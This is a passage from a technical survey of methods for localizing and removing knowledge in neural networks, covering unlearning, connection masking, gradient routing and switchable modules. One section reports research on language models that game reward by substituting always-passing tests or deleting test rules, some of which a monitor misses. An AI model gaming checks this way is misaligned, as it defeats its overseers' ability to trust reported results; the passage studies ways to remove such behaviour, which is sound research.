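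A mask can force the choice at a branching point. Suppose the weights are (2, 1, −3) and an image produces the activations (1, 2, 1). The sum is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the image goes right. If a mask zeroes the first two neurons, the sum is −3 and the image goes left. Other images will go left too, because activations in this layer are never negative and only the negative weight still counts. (If the third activation happens to be zero, the sum is zero and the image goes right, so Hada and colleagues also add a small positive number to the neurons they keep.)

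A mask that forces every choice on the tree's path to one class assigns all images to that class. A mask that forces only the last choice away from a class keeps the tree from ever predicting it. A mask can also change predictions of one class to another, but only if the two classes share their last branching point.

These guarantees hold for the tree, but the network's later layers may use the activations differently, so Hada and colleagues applied the masks to the network itself. They tested VGG16, an image network, on 16 classes of ImageNet photographs. The tree misclassified 7.9% of test images and the network 6.8%. Using masks that depended on only about 200 of the layer's 8,192 neurons, they could make the network assign nearly every image to whichever class they chose. Suppressing a single class also generally worked, but better for some classes than others. In a smaller network for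 MNIST digits, about 40 of 800 neurons were enough.

A decision tree can classify images using only a few neurons partly because individual neurons are tied to particular classes. When Hada and colleagues mixed the activations reversibly, which kept all the information but spread it over different numbers, a tree that used few of the mixed values misclassified 11.3% of images.

The masks act on one layer near the output and leave earlier layers unchanged, so a network that can no longer output the label "Siberian husky" still computes the activations that distinguish a husky from a wolf.

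### Cutting connections

The method in *Circuit Breaking* removes connections between units and leaves the units in place. Because the residual stream is a sum, the researchers can treat each term that a head or MLP layer reads from it as a separate connection. GPT-2 Small has 11,611 connections between its input, heads, MLP layers and output. Cutting the connection from one head to a later one changes only what the later head reads, and all other units still receive the first head's output. The method can therefore remove one of a head's functions without removing the others.

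The next step is to train a mask over the connections. Each connection gets a number w, which starts at 1 and can fall as low as 0. If v is the earlier unit's output and μ is a replacement (zero or the unit's average), the later unit receives

w·v + (1 − w)·μ.

Training adjusts these numbers, and no weights, to make the following quantity small:

L(ordinary) − α·L(unwanted) + λ·R.

The first term is the model's error on ordinary examples. The second rewards errors on examples of the unwanted behavior, and α sets how much they count. R is a penalty for cutting connections, and its weight λ grows during training, so the search can first find cuts that work and then restore those it doesn't need. Finally, the program rounds every w to 0 or 1. (The masks in *Piggyback*, by contrast, are binary throughout training.)

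Rounding could undo the result if many connections were half cut. In one experiment, the researchers discouraged half cuts by adding a penalty of √(1 − w) for each connection, where w is the fraction of the connection kept. One complete cut then adds a penalty of 1, while two half cuts add 2 × √0.5, or about 1.41.

That experiment used a small network for MNIST digits, with 50 hidden neurons and about 38,000 connections. The goal was to make it fail on the digit 3, given only 30 examples of that digit. The researchers had paired the digits arbitrarily and given the network one output per pair, so that the mask couldn't simply cut off the output for 3 without ruining another digit too. The mask cut 400 connections. Accuracy on new 3s fell from nearly 100% to 21%, about the same as guessing among five outputs, while accuracy on the other digits fell from 99% to 97%.

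In GPT-2 Small, the unwanted behaviour was writing toxic text. The researchers used 10,000 passages from the web as ordinary examples and highly toxic comments from the forum 4chan as unwanted ones. The mask cut 12 connections when the replacement value was zero, and 84 when it was the average. The researchers then had the models continue toxic prompts, and a classifier scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1. The "worst prompts" are those for which the original model's continuation scored above 0.9.

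| Model | Toxicity, all prompts | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 connections cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| All weights retrained for the same goal | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

Cutting a thousandth of the connections barely affected the model's performance on ordinary text, but most of the toxicity remained. Retraining all the weights nearly eliminated the toxicity. However, the retrained model became much worse at predicting ordinary text that followed toxic text, so some of its low toxicity may come from incoherent answers.

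Training was meant to make the masked models worse at predicting toxic text, but it had little effect. Loss on toxic comments rose from 4.954 to 5.027 with 12 cuts and fell to 4.895 with 84. The model with 84 cuts writes less toxic text than the original but predicts it slightly better, which suggests that it retains most of what it had learned about such text.

### Looking up a fact and giving the answer

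Which part of a model someone changes can matter as much as how they change it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of choosing the part, using three language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and facts such as which sport an athlete plays. Earlier research had found that language models recall these facts in two stages. Early MLP layers look up the athlete and add the sport to the residual stream. Later attention heads and MLPs extract the sport and turn it into an answer.

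Most methods locate a fact by patching one component after another and measuring how much the output changes. Guo and colleagues tested causal tracing, which does this directly, and attribution patching, a faster approximation. Both tended to select late layers, although causal tracing also selected some early ones in one of the models.

Locating a fact by its mechanism means finding where the model first produces the information. Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the sport from the activations after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose steeply from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8, so the researchers treated the MLPs in these layers as the ones that look up the fact.

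The researchers then trained only the selected components to stop linking basketball players with basketball. The lookup layers and the components selected by output had the same number of parameters. The table shows the resulting accuracies in percent. Lower scores are better in the two basketball columns, and MMLU measures general ability.

| Part of the model trained | Basketball, original wording | Basketball, multiple choice | Other sports | MMLU |
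|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Selected by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

After training on the components selected by attribution patching, the model never gave the right sport in the original wording but still chose it in 76.7% of multiple-choice questions. Training the whole model worked far better than training only these components, which were chosen by their effect on the output. Training the lookup layers had a much smaller advantage over training the whole model. Guessing among the four sports offered would give 25%, so a score of 11% suggests the model partly learned to avoid the answer "basketball".

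The location of the change matters, as a small example shows. Suppose a model looks up activations k₁ and k₂ for two basketball players, and its score for "basketball" is e × k, where k is the player's activation and e is a weight shared by both players. All three values are 1. Setting e to 0 removes both answers, but setting k₁ and k₂ to 0 does too, so the two changes can't be distinguished by testing those answers. They can be distinguished with a multiple-choice question that the model answers using k through a different weight, because setting e to 0 leaves k intact.

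Retraining both models on only the first player can also distinguish them. In the model where e is 0, the gradient raises e, which also restores the second player's answer. In the model where k₁ and k₂ are 0, the gradient raises only k₁, so the second player's answer stays lost.

Guo and colleagues ran a test of this kind by training models to give wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes, retraining them on the right sports for half of these athletes, and then asking about the other half. Models that had been changed in the places selected by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the lost answers, while those changed in the lookup layers recovered about 20%. Training the whole model was again competitive with training the lookup layers. Probes gave similar evidence, as they could still identify the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models changed by the output-based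 methods.

They also tried masks that set individual weights to zero and left the rest unchanged, much as *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023) had done to find the weights behind particular facts. When the mask could use only components selected for their effect on the output, zeroing relatively few weights stopped the model from answering "basketball" when the prompt kept its original wording. But only masks over the lookup layers also worked on multiple-choice questions. A search that scores the answer and penalizes each zeroed weight will therefore tend to choose weights close to the output, where zeroing a few can block an answer regardless of how the model produced it.

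The locations of the zeroed weights mostly support this explanation. On a second set of facts, a mask that could zero weights anywhere in the model zeroed 1.3% of those in the heads that extract facts, but only 0.1% of those in the lookup layers. A mask restricted to the components selected by causal tracing affected both stages about equally, so its failure may have some other cause.

### Planting facts in known weights

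Guo and colleagues had to infer where the models stored the facts. Comparing two locating methods only shows whether they agree, so testing a method's accuracy requires facts whose location is known in advance.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, taught two language models facts about fictitious authors while letting only the outgoing weights of a random 10% of MLP neurons change. They then tried to make the models forget the facts by changing either the same weights or those of a different random 10% of neurons. With the four unlearning methods they tested, changing the weights that had been trained on the facts gave no significantly better balance between forgetting these facts and keeping others. They conclude that successful unlearning doesn't depend on changing one particular set of weights.

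But Lee and colleagues measured success only by what the models output. Changes elsewhere in a model can cancel a planted fact's effect without erasing the fact, as unit n cancels unit p. Changing the wrong location could then score as well as changing the right one, even though the fact is still in the weights.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built a testbed that can reveal this. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on personal details of 1,200 invented people, such as email addresses and driver's license numbers. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the model's layers. When the training text was about someone in a group, they updated only that group's weights. With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models memorized too little to be useful.

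An unlearning method then has to remove details about people in three of the groups and keep those about people in the other three. Boglioni and colleagues check which weights the method changed, using a precision score. The score is the probability that a random weight from the groups to be forgotten shows more sign of targeted change than a random weight from elsewhere. A perfect method would score 1, and one that ignores location would score 0.5. They try several ways of measuring change, such as its size or whether it reversed what the weight had learned, and credit each unlearning method with its best score.

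They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit edits a few early and middle MLP layers, MemFlex uses gradients to select parts of the model, and SimNPO trains the whole model to make the unwanted answers less likely. They compared these with OracleGrad, which receives the correct mask and changes only the weights in it. The results for email addresses were:

| Method | Forgotten text still reproduced, 1B model (%) | Forgotten text still reproduced, 7B model (%) | Change in MMLU, 7B model (points) | Precision, 1B model |
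|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 37.1 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 1.6 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 9.8 | −28.8 | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 1.6 | −1.5 | 0.915 |

None of the three existing methods found the right weights. Precision was no better in the 7-billion-parameter model, although that model reproduced as little of the forgotten text after MemFlex as after OracleGrad. SimNPO was the strongest of the three in the smaller model, but it badly damaged the general ability of the larger one. OracleGrad had high precision because it was given the right weights, but its other results show that a very simple training method can remove the details with little other damage if it changes those weights.

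To test whether the details were really gone, Boglioni and colleagues trained the models briefly on other invented people and then asked repeatedly about the forgotten ones. Many email addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after OracleGrad, but SimNPO resisted as well as OracleGrad for phone and license numbers. After MemFlex, the larger model leaked no phone numbers, even though MemFlex's precision there was 0.5. A method can therefore resist this attack without changing the right weights.

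It's also unclear how much of OracleGrad's advantage comes from location, because its training objective differs from those of the other methods. Lee and colleagues kept the objective the same and varied only the location, but they didn't try to recover the facts. Running OracleGrad once with the correct mask and once with a random mask of the same size, then attacking both models, would settle the question.

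### What stays in the weights

Other evidence suggests that unlearning often suppresses knowledge without erasing it. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) locates vectors in a model's weights that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly kept the model from using them. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

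*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) compares models that behave alike but have different weights. The researchers took a model that had unlearned a skill, such as Korean or multiplication, and trained a second, randomly initialised model to imitate its outputs. Judged by their outputs, both models had forgotten the skill equally well, but the first relearned it quickly and the second much more slowly. The first model's weights must therefore have retained something that its outputs didn't pass on to the second.

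Training puts little pressure on a model to erase knowledge when suppressing it is enough. The usual objective rewards wrong answers on the unwanted examples and right answers on everything else, and a small change near the output can achieve both. Erasing the knowledge is more likely to harm other abilities if they use the same weights or activations.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small language models on Wikipedia, varying how strongly the training separated biology from other subjects, and then made each model unlearn biology. For the same amount of forgetting, the best-separated models lost about a quarter as much performance on other subjects as the least separated one under two of the three unlearning methods. Under the third, the difference was small and within the margin of error.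 The training used to separate biology may have changed the models in other ways too, but all six had the same data and unlearning methods.

A finished model may have no small set of weights that holds one body of knowledge and nothing else. Boglioni and colleagues therefore suggest confining sensitive material to chosen weights during training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) supports this approach. After ordinary unlearning, a model recovered the removed knowledge in 50 steps of retraining, compared with 350 for a model trained with later removal in mind.

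## Masking gradients so that a part can later be removed, 2024 to 2025

A developer can decide before training where a network will store a body of knowledge, and so avoid searching the finished network for the weights behind it. For example, the developer can reserve some units for virology, arrange for text about virology to change mainly those units, and delete them when training ends.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general method for training a network so that a part can later be removed. The method masks the gradients, which describe how the error would change with each weight, but not the activations.

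### One update

A training step with gradient routing goes as follows.

1. Run the network on an example with every unit on, and measure the error.
2. Work backward from the error to calculate the gradients, multiplying them along the way by a mask that depends on the example's label.
3. Change the weights according to the masked gradients.

In step 2, the slope of the error L with respect to a unit v normally adds up one term for each unit u that v feeds into. Gradient routing puts a factor α in front of each term:

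∂L/∂v = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ · ∂L/∂u · ∂u/∂v.

If every α is 1, training proceeds as usual. An α of 0 blocks learning along its connection, and a negative α reverses it. Each category of data has its own set of α factors.

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and outputs y = ax + bx. Part A holds a and is reserved for one topic, and part B holds b. Both weights start at 0.1, the input is 1 and the correct output is 1. The network outputs 0.2, so with an error of ½(y − 1)², the gradient is −0.8 for both weights. The example is labelled with the reserved topic, so its mask is (1, 0) and the masked gradients are −0.8 and 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, a rises to 0.5 and b stays at 0.1.

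Part B supplied half of the output but was not updated. It still affected what A learned, since without B the output would have been 0.1 and a would have risen to 0.55. *PackNet* also trains some weights while frozen ones contribute, but it has to train on its tasks one after another. With gradient masking, each example carries its own label, so the topics can come in any order.

### Splitting an encoding of digits

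Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from the list. Their autoencoder compressed each MNIST digit into 32 numbers. Images of the digits 0 to 4 could train the encoder only through one half of the list, and images of 5 to 9 only through the other half. The researchers also penalized large values in the list.

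To find out what the half for 5 to 9 contained, they trained a new decoder on that half alone and measured its average error per pixel.

| How the autoencoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing and penalty | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Penalty only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Only on 5–9, no penalty | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Only on 5–9, with penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |

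With gradient routing, the new decoder produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The fourth row shows a weakness of data filtering, since an encoder that had never processed a 0 or a 4 still kept enough information to rebuild them. Digits share strokes, so what the encoder learned from some digits also helped it encode the others.

Much of this separation came from the penalty, though. Without it, gradient routing failed to separate the two groups, and the penalty combined with filtering came fairly close to the result in the first row. Unlike filtering, routing produced a single network that could still rebuild all ten digits. Cloud and colleagues call this split unnatural for the network, which is why it needed such a heavy penalty. A similar split in a network that classifies photographs reduced accuracy significantly.

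### Removing a subject from a language model

For language models, Cloud and colleagues added new neurons, trained with gradient routing, and then deleted those neurons. They tested this on a transformer with 28 million parameters, using 400,000 simple children's stories. They aimed to remove whatever the model learned from stories that mention trees, forests or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data.

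The researchers added 64 neurons to the MLP in each of the first five layers. Words typical of the tree stories trained the new neurons normally. For the original neurons in those layers, the mask value on such words went as low as −0.75, which trained these neurons to predict the words worse. The researchers then deleted the new neurons and repaired some of the damage by training briefly on 64 other stories.

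Because the mask value is negative, the original neurons might learn to make "tree" less likely while the new ones make it more likely. Deleting the new neurons would then leave only the suppression, and the model would do badly on tree stories without having lost any knowledge. Cloud and colleagues had the same worry, but preliminary measurements were evidence against it. Compared with a model that had never trained on tree stories, their model did worse on the words in those stories that they had not routed and better on the words they had.

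When some tree stories lacked a label, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability to model tree stories than data filtering did, both immediately and after the researchers retrained the models on 64 tree stories. When every story was labeled, filtering was the most resistant to retraining. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and routing more data increased this harm.

Samples from models trained on more stories show this drawback. Given an opening about a big oak tree, the filtered model continued fluently but described the oak as a person: "He was very shiny and bright, and his name was Bob." The routed model continued with "So one day it got a yummy." It also made mistakes in a story about a kind girl, whose opening didn't mention a tree. Both models lacked knowledge of trees, but the routed model had also lost some of its grammar.

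A larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine". Gradients from these tokens updated 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting the neurons raised the loss on virology text by 1.69 and on ordinary web text by 1.94, so the immediate damage wasn't selective. The researchers then trained the model briefly on web text and then on two virology examples, after which the remaining increase in loss was 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on web text. Excluding the 20 tokens from the calculation lowered the virology increase only slightly, to 0.17, which is good evidence that the neurons had held more than those particular words.

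### An agent under partial supervision

Labels are especially scarce in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent on a grid of 25 squares, one holding a diamond and another a ghost. They wanted it to go to the diamond. In most episodes, however, the training program could detect only that the agent had reached one of the two, not which one, and the agent could observe which squares were under supervision.

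The obvious training method penalizes the agent for reaching a ghost under supervision and rewards it for reaching anything else. An agent trained this way learned to avoid supervised ghosts but walk to unsupervised ones whenever they were closer than the diamond.

With gradient routing, the agent got the same reward for either square. It had two subnetworks and a gate that set how much each contributed. When the program could identify the square the agent had reached, it updated only the subnetwork reserved for that square and trained the gate to favor it. Otherwise it updated the whole network. After training, the researchers set the gate to use only the diamond subnetwork. This agent did about as well with supervision of 5% of squares as the others did with 30%, but it still walked over a ghost that lay on the shortest path to the diamond. The method depends on the remaining subnetwork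 behaving sensibly by itself, which Cloud and colleagues say isn't guaranteed.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied gradient routing to language models that cheat by earning reward in ways the developer didn't intend. Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target and return both its answer and a test of that answer. A monitor detected when the model substituted a test that always passes, but missed its other ways of cheating. Penalizing the detected cheating eliminated it, but the model then removed a rule from the test in about 26% of attempts.

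Ward and colleagues instead added two sets of neurons to every MLP. When the monitor flagged an attempt, they updated only the first set, and otherwise they updated both. Before they removed the first set, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts. Afterward it almost never cheated, and when cheating was impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had at the start of training. When they updated both sets on every attempt and then removed one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so most of the reduction in cheating came from limiting flagged updates to one set.

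They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded programming sessions. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When explicitly told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered sessions cheated roughly 30% of the time. They trained only one model per method, and most methods did about equally well without the instruction to cheat.

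### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues argue for gradient routing over the seemingly simpler option of leaving the labeled text out of training, because routing also catches some of the unwanted text that the labels miss. They call this absorption. Labeled examples build up features in the reserved part of the network. Those features then help to predict unlabeled text on the same topic, which reduces the error and leaves less for the rest of the network to learn.

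The two-weight network shows how this can happen. After one labeled example, a is 0.5 and b is 0.1. A second labeled example raises a to 0.7 and the output to 0.8. The next example has the same topic but no label, so both weights can learn from it. The error is only −0.2, and each weight rises by 0.1. This brings the output to 1 and the error to zero, so there is nothing more to learn. Removing A reduces the output to 0.2.

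With filtering, the labeled examples would be absent and B would face the unlabeled one alone. The error would be −0.9, and b would rise from 0.1 to 0.55 in one step and approach 1 with further examples. If labeled and unlabeled examples are mixed at random, both weights start at zero and the steps are small, routing leaves B with a share of the answer equal to

(1 − p) / (2 − p),

where p is the share of examples with labels. This is a third when half of the examples have labels and an eleventh when 90% do. Some unlabeled knowledge therefore still reaches B, and more of it would if A responded only to the labeled examples.

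Absorption requires the reserved part to be active while the model trains on unlabeled text. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, which gives each layer one MLP for labeled tree stories and another for all other stories, and runs only one of them on each story. Unlabeled tree stories go through the general MLP, which has to learn about trees because the tree MLP is off. Removing the tree MLP was ineffective unless every tree story was labeled.

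Another of their experiments gives weaker evidence of absorption. They trained a model so that the token "California" could change only one entry of the residual stream in the middle layers. Afterward, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". But language models tend to give related words similar output weights, so an entry aligned with "California" would probably align with "Oregon" even without absorption.

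Ward and colleagues point out another possible explanation in reinforcement learning. A model already earning reward from detected cheating has less to gain from undetected cheating, so it may never develop the undetected kind. This would explain their result with Qwen3-8B, but not the result with the programming sessions, because those sessions were fixed in advance.

### Selective Gradient Masking

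Missing labels are a practical problem for anyone who filters training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the guessing baseline. A stricter classifier catches more harmful text but also discards more harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites a classifier that finds 98% of hazardous biology text, but less than half of what it flags is hazardous.

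*Beyond Data Filtering* introduces a version of gradient routing called Selective Gradient Masking. It reserves one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in every layer, and treats text in three ways:

| Text | Units on during the run | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the topic to remove | all | only the reserved ones |
| Unlabeled | all | all |
| Confidently labeled as something else | all except the reserved ones | all except the reserved ones |

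The last row gives the model practice at working without the reserved part. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

Selective Gradient Masking differs from Cloud and colleagues' earlier method mainly in where the mask acts. Suppose a neuron outside the reserved part computes h = ux and contributes wh to the output. Cloud and colleagues block the gradient at h, so u can't change and earlier layers receive no gradient through this neuron. But w still changes in response to the text, because its gradient is the slope of the error at the output times h, which the mask doesn't affect. Selective Gradient Masking calculates all the gradients normally and then sets those for u and w to zero. Earlier layers still receive the full gradient, which can update their reserved weights.

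One experiment used gradient masking to try to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabeled, the masked model was nearly as bad at Spanish as a model trained on no Spanish. A model trained on text filtered to remove Spanish, but with the same 1% missed, was noticeably better at Spanish. The masked model's English was about as good as the filtered model's had been 80% of the way through training.

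The researchers measured how much knowledge escaped the reserved part by estimating how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. When 144 million Spanish tokens, a fifth of the total, were unlabeled, an ordinary model would need 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. For filtering, the figure would be 100% by definition. This leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. It may be an underestimate, because a damaged model can have a high loss merely from giving Spanish words extremely low probabilities. The researchers corrected for this elsewhere but not here.

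They also looked for absorption directly by measuring how strongly each kind of text would change each part of the trained model if no mask were applied. Spanish text would have changed the reserved weights much more than English text would, while the difference between the two languages was much smaller for the other weights. Ward and colleagues found no strong separation of this kind in exploratory experiments and describe their own evidence for absorption as weak. Routing can work when labels are missing, but it isn't settled how much of this is due to absorption.

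### Biology in Wikipedia

A more realistic experiment used a 254-million-parameter model and English Wikipedia, with biology as the topic to remove and labels from Wikipedia's own article classifier. The researchers compared masking with a weak filter, which left out biology articles, and a strict one, which also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. For each resulting model, they report the share of computing that an ordinary model could have saved and still done as well, so a high figure means poor knowledge.

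| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge and preserved more knowledge of neighboring subjects than the strict filter did. The filtered models improved on general knowledge because the computing saved by filtering was used to train them on more general text. The weak filter removed almost as much biology knowledge as masking and did far less damage to medicine and chemistry. The researchers acknowledge that filtering could be practical in a case like this, but they expect larger models to learn more from the few texts that a filter misses.

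Next, the researchers retrained each model on an even mix of biology and other articles until it matched an unfiltered model on biology. The masked and strictly filtered models each needed 350 steps and the weakly filtered model needed 325, compared with 50 after ordinary unlearning. Part of the masked model's resistance to relearning may come from its being weaker overall. Compared with less-trained filtered models that had the same general knowledge, it took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one, and it improved faster at first. The researchers infer that masking had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

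### What it costs

A developer using gradient routing has to make many choices, including which tokens to route, how many units to reserve and how strongly to mask. In a blog post also titled *Gradient Routing*, Cloud and colleagues say that careful tuning was necessary and might be too expensive for large models. Some abilities may also be hard to separate. For example, the skills of a security researcher and a hacker overlap, so removing one set would damage the other. The researchers suggest isolating the tendency to misuse such skills instead, but further training after removal could bring the tendency back.

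Selective Gradient Masking has been tested only on small models and harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and the tests measured loss rather than what the models could do. Removing knowledge from the weights also doesn't stop a user from supplying it in a prompt.

The removable part may also be of little use while it is in place. Before removal, the Wikipedia model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computing. Reserving more neurons and letting biology text change some shared weights reduced this figure to 30%. However, the model then kept more biology after removal, when the equivalent figure was 88% instead of 99%. Performance before removal matters to a developer who wants to offer both versions. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) offers both using modules that can be switched on or off.

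### Masks computed from the text

All these methods require the developer to name the topic before training. A proposal by guydar, in *Localization By Design via Semantic Dropout Masks*, would leave that choice until afterward. The model first learns basic language from simple text, and those weights are then frozen. A second set of weights, starting at zero, learns everything else. For each text x, the model uses

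W(x) = W_frozen + M(x) ⊙ W_adapt,

where M(x) is a mask computed from the meaning of the text. An encoder turns the text into a vector, a random matrix multiplies the vector, and a threshold turns the results into zeros and ones. Texts with similar meanings get similar masks, so they train many of the same weights.

To remove a topic later, the developer collects some examples of it, averages their masks and deletes the weights that most of the masks turn on. Unrelated texts should share very few weights. If each mask turns on one weight in 10,000, a model with a billion adaptable weights uses 100,000 of them for each text, and two unrelated texts share about ten.

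The proposal includes no experiments. It would need no topic labels, but it would depend on the encoder to identify which texts belong together. Unlike gradient routing, it would switch weights off while the network runs, so what the model learns from one topic would be available to another only where their masks overlap. The model might then have to learn the same things separately for related topics, which guydar lists as one of the main difficulties.

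## Knowledge that can be switched off at use, 2026

Deleting the reserved part of a network leaves the developer with one model that lacks the knowledge stored there. A vaccine laboratory needs a model that knows virology, but the developer may not want to offer that knowledge to everyone. The developer could filter the training data differently for different users, but each version of the model would need its own training run, and four sensitive topics could require up to 16 versions. Two designs from 2026 replace these versions with one trained model, and the provider chooses which parts to mask each time it runs.

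### A module for each topic

Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, worked with Anthropic on a design called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). Each MLP in the transformer has a large core and several small modules, one for each topic that the developer may want to withhold. If h is what the MLP reads from the residual stream, its output is

Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h).

E₁ is the core, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and each mᵢ is 0 or 1. The core is always on, so m₁ = 1. An MLP's output is a sum over neurons, so a module is a group of extra neurons that share one switch.

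During training, the label on each batch of text decides which parts run and which parts change:

| Text | Parts that run | Parts that change |
|---|---|---|
| General | the core, sometimes with one random module | all parts that run |
| One of the topics | the core and that topic's module | the module every time, the core some of the time |

The core includes the attention heads and everything else outside the modules. Training on topic text is a form of gradient routing in which an adjustable share of the batches also updates the core. If virology text never updated the core, the core would miss useful general knowledge in that text, but if it always did, virology knowledge would spread beyond its module. In the main experiments, the share was 30% or 50%. Using a random module on general text trains the core to work both with and without a module.

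### Compute ratio

Roland and colleagues compare every model with a baseline, an ordinary transformer of the same size trained on all the text. They record the baseline's loss on each topic throughout its training and fit a curve,

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α),

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. Reading the curve backward converts any loss into a number of steps. A model's compute ratio on a topic is the number of steps that the baseline needs to reach the model's loss, divided by the number it needs to reach its own final loss.

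Suppose the baseline's loss on virology reaches 3.2 at step 5,000 and 3.0 at step 10,000, when training ends. A model with a loss of 3.2 then has a compute ratio of 0.5, and a model with a loss below 3.0 has a ratio above 1.

At a ratio of 0.5, less than half of the knowledge is missing. Loss falls quickly at first and slowly later, so a model halfway through training has already learned most of what it will learn. If α is 0.1 and s₀ is negligible, training for half as long raises the loss by only about 7%. The ratio also seldom gets close to zero, because general text teaches the grammar and much of the vocabulary that a virology paper uses. A model trained on filtered text is the best guide to how low the ratio could go.

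Roland and colleagues also used compute ratios to measure the effects of GRAM's two training settings in a small model trained on stories. The first setting is the share of topic batches that change the core. When they raised it from none to all, the ratio on removed topics rose from 0.69 to 0.89, so removal became less effective, while the ratio on kept topics rose from 0.88 to 1.04. The second setting is the share of general batches that include a random module. When none did, the core's ratio on general stories was 0.98 by itself but only 0.87 with a module on. When all did, the core came to depend on having a module on, which is the co-adaptation that dropout was invented to prevent, and its ratio without one fell to 0.79.

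### From stories to dual-use text

The stories came from a synthetic collection of 2 million, each labeled with one of 48 topics. Four topics got modules, and the other 44 served as general text. Roland and colleagues trained one GRAM model with 26 million parameters and five filtered models. One filtered model was trained on the general stories alone, and the other four each added a single topic. On topics the models were supposed to keep, the average ratio was 0.95 for GRAM and 0.96 for filtering. On general stories, it was 0.94 for GRAM and 0.96 for filtering.

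Roland and colleagues also give the results for each topic when all four modules are off:

| Topic removed | Trained without the topic | GRAM with modules off |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Aliens | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Bygone eras | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cultural traditions | 0.84 | 0.85 |

GRAM matches filtering even where filtering hardly works, such as on stories set in the past. A model can apparently learn most of what it needs to predict those stories from stories about other subjects. The samples suggest that removing a module leaves the writing intact. Given an opening in which a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring sound, the model wrote about a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and about tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

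The next model had 800 million parameters and trained on about 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. Its four modules were for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a less common programming language that stood in for specialized software. Each topic had only about 40 million tokens. The general text included papers from other fields in the same format, so that the modules couldn't gain much from learning how papers are laid out.

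Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering and two other methods. One trains a model on general text, freezes it, and trains a small set of extra weights, known as a LoRA adapter, for each topic. The other, MaxEnt, is an unlearning method that trains an already trained model to spread its predictions evenly on the unwanted text. The table shows ratios averaged over five versions, one with no topics and four with one topic each.

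| Method | Training cost | General text | Topics kept | Topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 5 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| GRAM | 1 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Filtering plus LoRA | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| MaxEnt | 1 | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 |

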